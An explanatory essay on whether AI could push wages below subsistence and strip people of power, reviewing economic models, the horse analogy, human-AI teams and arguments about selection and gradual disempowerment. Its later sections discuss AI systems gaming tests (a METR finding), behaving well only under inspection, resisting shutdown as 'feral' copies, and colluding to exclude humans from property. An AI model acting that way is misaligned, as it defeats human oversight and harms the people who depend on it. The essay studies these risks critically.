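Even if machines did every task better than people, employers might still hire people for some work, because machines could cost more or be in short supply. It is harder to tell whether that work would pay enough to live on, and whether people whose work was worth little would keep any power over what happens.

### Comparative advantage

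Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 60 contracts or answer 120 letters, while a person can draft 1 contract or answer 6 letters. The machine is better at both, but it gives up only 2 letters to draft a contract, while the person gives up 6. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in letters, which means giving up less of other output to do them. If the person spends an hour on letters, the machine saves 3 minutes, in which it can draft 3 contracts instead of the 1 the person could have drafted.

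The economist David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour makes everything more cheaply. It gives good reason to expect that people could always find something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. An employer will pay the person at most what 3 minutes of machine time costs. That is $20 if the machine costs $400 an hour, but only $1 if it costs $20 an hour, even though the person's comparative advantage in letters is the same in both cases.

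Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive once machines can do the same work as people. When only people can work, wages can't stay that low, because starvation would make workers scarce. With machines, the minimum is the cost of running one, which may be less than the price of a person's food.

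Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a wage limit of $20 an hour would fall to about $1.50 in a year. But doing well on a benchmark is not the same as doing a job, and the limit applies only where a machine can do the whole task.

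Computing power is also still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. While the best machines are in short supply, their owners will use them for the most valuable tasks and may pay people well to do the rest.

### What happened to working horses

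Horses are the usual test case. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their role as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs on farms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee examined the comparison in a 2015 article, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were taking over long-distance transport. By 1960 only about 3 million remained.

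The sixty years of growth are a reason not to take comfort from two centuries of rising wages. Railways brought more goods to more stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. This made horses more valuable for decades, until another machine could do the remaining work. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that all of Britain's working horses could have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

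In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to expect a better outcome for people. The first is that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, while AI's lead over people varies from job to job. In the example above, the machine is 60 times as fast as the person at contracts but only 20 times as fast at letters, and this difference makes the person worth hiring for letters.

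The history of the tractor doesn't fit his description of horses, because horses kept the job of weeding between rows until engineers built a tractor that could do it. Gaps in what AI can do may protect people for a similar period, but developers are working to close those gaps.

Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because machines let each of them produce much more. How far this helps depends on how quickly technology that assists people improves compared with technology that replaces them. *learning more from horse employment history* gives a toy model in which people can stay employed indefinitely if the assisting technology improves fast enough. In the model, if that technology improves by 1 to 2 percent a year while full automation improves by more than 10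 percent, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

Tabarrok's third reason is that people own the machines and choose how to spend the proceeds. Consumers spent most of the gains from engines on things that horses couldn't provide, but he expects them to spend much of the gains from AI on things that people can provide, such as health care and restaurant meals. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also stress that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote for a share of the gains.

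However, the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 percent of the country's corporate shares, according to the Federal Reserve. Most people would have to rely on their votes or on selling something to shareholders.

Tabarrok also describes what would prove him wrong. He would worry if AI's raw intelligence stopped improving while robotics advanced greatly. His worst case is a fairly expensive robot with human-like intelligence, which could replace people in many jobs without producing the new technology and extra income that he expects will support wages.

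### Two models of wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. Labour earns more than machines as long as it is the scarcer of the two.

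Suppose there are 10 units of capital for each worker and machines can do 80 percent of the tasks. Dividing the 10 units of capital by that share gives 12.5, while dividing one worker by the remaining 20 percent gives 5. Labour is therefore scarcer than capital, and wages are high. When machines can do 10 out of every 11 tasks, both figures are 11, and labour has lost the advantage of being scarcer.

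In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this much capital, automation first raises wages, which peak at nearly seven times their original level when machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. Wages are back at their original level by the time machines can do 91 percent. Rising pay in such an economy would therefore not rule out a later collapse.

People can also save and invest, which adds capital and makes labour scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

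| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, forever | Rise steadily while output grows about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
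| Burst of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If some tasks always remain for people, the effect on wages depends on how fast machines take over the others. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest when that rate is 9 percent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if machines never take over every task.

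"Collapse" here means that wages fall to what a person would produce with no machines at all, and they stay there because the basic model holds general technology constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines speed up research, wages benefit along with everything else. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, the outlook gets worse. Even under business as usual, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

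Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where the economy ends up if AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not.

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computers to do it. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

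By Restrepo's figures, this could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and all the world's computers at 10<sup>21</sup>. By the lower estimate, the brains of 4 billion workers together perform 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, so computing power would have to grow 40,000-fold to match them. That would take about 15 years at one doubling a year. If AI systems need less computing than a brain to do the same work, it would take less time.

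Restrepo also derives an encouraging result, that total wages in a world with AGI can't be lower than in one without it. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so they would work outside the zone only if they earned at least as much there.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because it concerns total wages, so a translator could lose their entire wage while an electrician's rose. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power, not with wages just before AGI. During the transition, total wages can drop suddenly if the obstacle to automation is a missing method, because firms with plenty of chips will use the method as soon as someone finds it. If the obstacle is a shortage of chips, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument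 also fails if workers need land or energy that AI companies can outbid them for.

Barnett builds his case on that exception. If output depends on labour *L*, capital *K*, land *W* and technology *A*, a standard formula is

*Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for *a*, *b* and *c*, wages fall by 60 percent if AGI multiplies the supply of labour (*L*) by 10 and nothing else changes. If capital (*K*) also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology (*A*) would offset that fall.

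Barnett thinks technology might well keep ahead for many years. But each further tenfold expansion requires another 26 percent improvement in productivity, and he argues that physics must eventually limit such gains, since even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't come from the model, and the argument about physical limits doesn't apply to the next 20 years.

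All of these forecasts depend on whether customers will accept a machine, and nobody knows how much people will pay for a human worker once a better machine is nearly free. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for any lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical AI because it wasn't human. That is persuasive about medicine, but no amount of computing can supply the human champion that chess spectators want. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

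### Teams of people and machines

People might earn more by working with machines than by competing against them. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players may consult a computer. In 1998 he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with computers. Their skill was knowing which positions to have the computers examine and which answers to trust.

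Chess programs then improved until a human partner had little to add. In the world correspondence championship, players may use programs and have days to choose each move, and nearly all the games in recent finals have been draws. The partnership seems to have been valuable for about 15 years, though nobody can say exactly when it stopped being so.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform their better member when that was the person and underperform it when that was the AI.

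In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, but those who are bad at it are likely to overrule its correct answers.

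If that explanation is correct, a team that works well now will stop working well as the AI improves, unless the person's role changes. However, the experiments are limited because they came out between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly before people had much practice with chatbots, and because only about a tenth of the results concerned creating something, such as a text or an image. Teams did better at creating things than at making decisions.

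Newer medical studies show how much the division of work between doctors and AI matters. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, barely more than the 74 percent scored by those who couldn't, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software rated the risk in each scan to determine whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group and did 44 percent less reading. This is a success for radiologists and software working together, but a hospital that does the same number of scans would need fewer radiologists to read them.

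### Moravec's marsupials

People don't need jobs to have rights, as retired people and most children show. But Moravec thought economic competition could end in human extinction. In *Robot* (1999), he compared people with the marsupials of South America, which had evolved in isolation. He wrote that after a land bridge connected the continent to North America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing wiped out nearly all the marsupials in a few thousand years. He expected robots in a completely free market to do the same to people by bidding up the price of land, matter and energy until no human could afford to live.

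North and South America joined about 3 million years ago, and animals moved in both directions over millions of years. In 2020 Juan Carrillo and colleagues analysed about 20,000 fossil finds to learn why mammals of northern origin became so common in the south. They found that the imbalance arose because more of the native southern mammals died out. Northern mammals hadn't crossed at a higher rate or produced new species unusually quickly after crossing.

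This partly supports Moravec, since the natives did suffer disproportionate losses. But many of the animals that died out were not marsupials, and a higher rate of extinction doesn't show that competition caused it. The climate was also changing, and northern predators may have eaten some of the natives. Competition is an especially doubtful explanation for the loss of the marsupials' meat-eating relatives. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues reported in 2013 that these animals had been declining for millions of years and were mostly gone before the large northern carnivores arrived. More than a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

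The comparison also leaves out people's control over artificial minds, which matters more than the fossil dates. Marsupials didn't build the northern mammals, own them or decide which ones could breed. Moravec thought that people would have some protection for a while because real markets aren't completely free, and that governments could use taxes and laws to extend it.

### Natural selection among AI systems

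Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people will lose this control over which machines survive. Laid out in steps, his argument runs:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of system will spread more than others.
4. Natural selection operates wherever these three conditions hold, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour.
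5. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that could prevent this.
6. AI systems will become more capable than people in every domain.

Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people may lose control of the future.

The first three premises are Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and AI systems already meet them. Developers sell many models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that nobody uses. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

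Premise 4 is more doubtful because Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. He says that an AI that takes someone's job is often selfish in this sense. Tractors, which replaced farm workers, would also be selfish by this definition, so a system can be selfish without trying to take control.

His better examples involve systems that pursue goals. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. An agent that has become part of a company's daily operations is also harder to switch off than one that hasn't, so more of these embedded agents will survive. Both things can happen even if nobody wants a dangerous machine.

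To support premise 5, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. They understand much less about how a neural network chooses its answers, but companies switched to neural networks because they work better. This shows that developers will give up some transparency for performance, but not that they will accept an agent that disobeys them, since disobedience usually hurts performance.

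Premise 6 depends partly on the claim that AI could think at least a million times faster than people because chips are so much faster than neurons. Current reasoning models are much slower than that. But the argument doesn't depend on such a large advantage, because machines only somewhat more capable than people could still be hard to control if they were numerous and already ran important systems.

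In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, because they vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection tends to favour selfishness when it is blind, but AI development is closer to breeding, because people decide which systems to train, copy and release.

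People who breed AI systems could keep a selfish trait from spreading without catching every system that has it. Suppose 1 percent of systems have a trait that gives them 10 percent more copies in each generation. Without interference, they would make up half of all systems after about 48 generations. But if breeders found and removed just over 9 percent of the selfish systems in each generation, the trait would stop spreading. If the trait instead doubled the number of copies, they would have to remove half of the selfish systems each generation.

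Competition doesn't have to make inspectors careless. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. They say nuclear power also became safer under competition, which critics had expected to make it more dangerous.

Unlike an aeroplane, an AI could behave better during an inspection than it does in use. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can select only "external and visible characters", which applies well to AI. Hendrycks warns that training may reward systems for *appearing* useful, and METR has already found a model exploiting bugs in its tests instead of doing the work. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness from its breeders. That is a fair objection to the idea that natural selection would make AI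 selfish in the first place, but a goal that arose by accident in training could still survive if the AI hid it.

They also concede that domesticated AI systems wouldn't necessarily be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. And they agree with Hendrycks about the danger of *feral* AI systems, which would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Selection would then favour the systems best at surviving, including those that resisted being switched off. The disagreement is mostly about premise 5, and the answer depends on whether people keep control of copying.

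### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its people may face strikes, or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines take over these roles one at a time, people lose their means of resisting without anyone intending it.

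Each change would make the next more likely. A company that depends on AI would lobby for laws that suit AI, and those laws would help similar companies to grow. Governments would come to rely on taxes from these companies and have less reason to protect workers. Opting out would be hard, since a firm that kept people in charge might lose to one that didn't, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals.

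Oil states provide some evidence. A government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens, and in 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that such governments tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over many decades and finding no sign that growing oil wealth made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil, and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, at least for half a century.

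Pensioners are a second counterexample. Most of them produce nothing for the market, yet rich countries spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them. This is partly because pensioners vote in large numbers, but also because they have working children and younger voters expect to be old one day. A population with no useful work would still have its votes, but the machines would not one day join it, and their owners would not expect to.

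Kulveit and his colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from people losing influence to their losing it permanently. People could notice the trend and pass laws while they still had the power to enforce them. The slower the change, the more time they would have. If it took 40 years, voters would have about ten national elections in which to respond. The danger is greater if each step looks harmless or profitable at the time.

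### Whether property would protect people

If wages fell to almost nothing, people could still live on what they owned. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected the law to protect them. Machines or emulations that traded with one another would need laws to enforce contracts and secure property, and they would use the same laws with people. Taking the property of everyone who had become unproductive would alarm other owners, who might be next. Societies generally don't rob their retired members, even though younger people could overpower them.

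Yudkowsky expected sufficiently advanced AIs to agree among themselves to exclude people. They could respect one another's property, because each could defend itself or offer something in return, and divide up the property of anyone who could do neither. A rule that covers machines but not people is easy to state, so the machines could betray people without coming to distrust one another.

Many European aristocrats kept their land long after they had stopped being of much use to others. But the United States took land from Native Americans, often in violation of treaties, while protecting the property of its citizens, and settlers didn't conclude that their own farms were in danger. Between 1887 and 1934, tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Much of this loss was legal, under a law that Congress had presented as beneficial to the tribes.

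Hanson's argument is stronger if machines differ as much from one another as they do from people, because there would then be no obvious way to decide whom to exclude from the agreement. It is also stronger if people and machines depend on the same courts, banks and companies, because taking people's shares would disrupt businesses that the machines rely on. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the machines can verify one another's promises, perhaps by reading one another's code, because they then wouldn't need human institutions to enforce those promises.

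Even if the law protected property perfectly, that protection would help only people who owned some. After the economy had doubled five times, $100,000 of shares that grew in line with it would be worth $3.2 million, but someone with no savings would still have nothing and might face higher prices for land and food. Hanson has since proposed insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs, but people would have to buy it while they still had wages.
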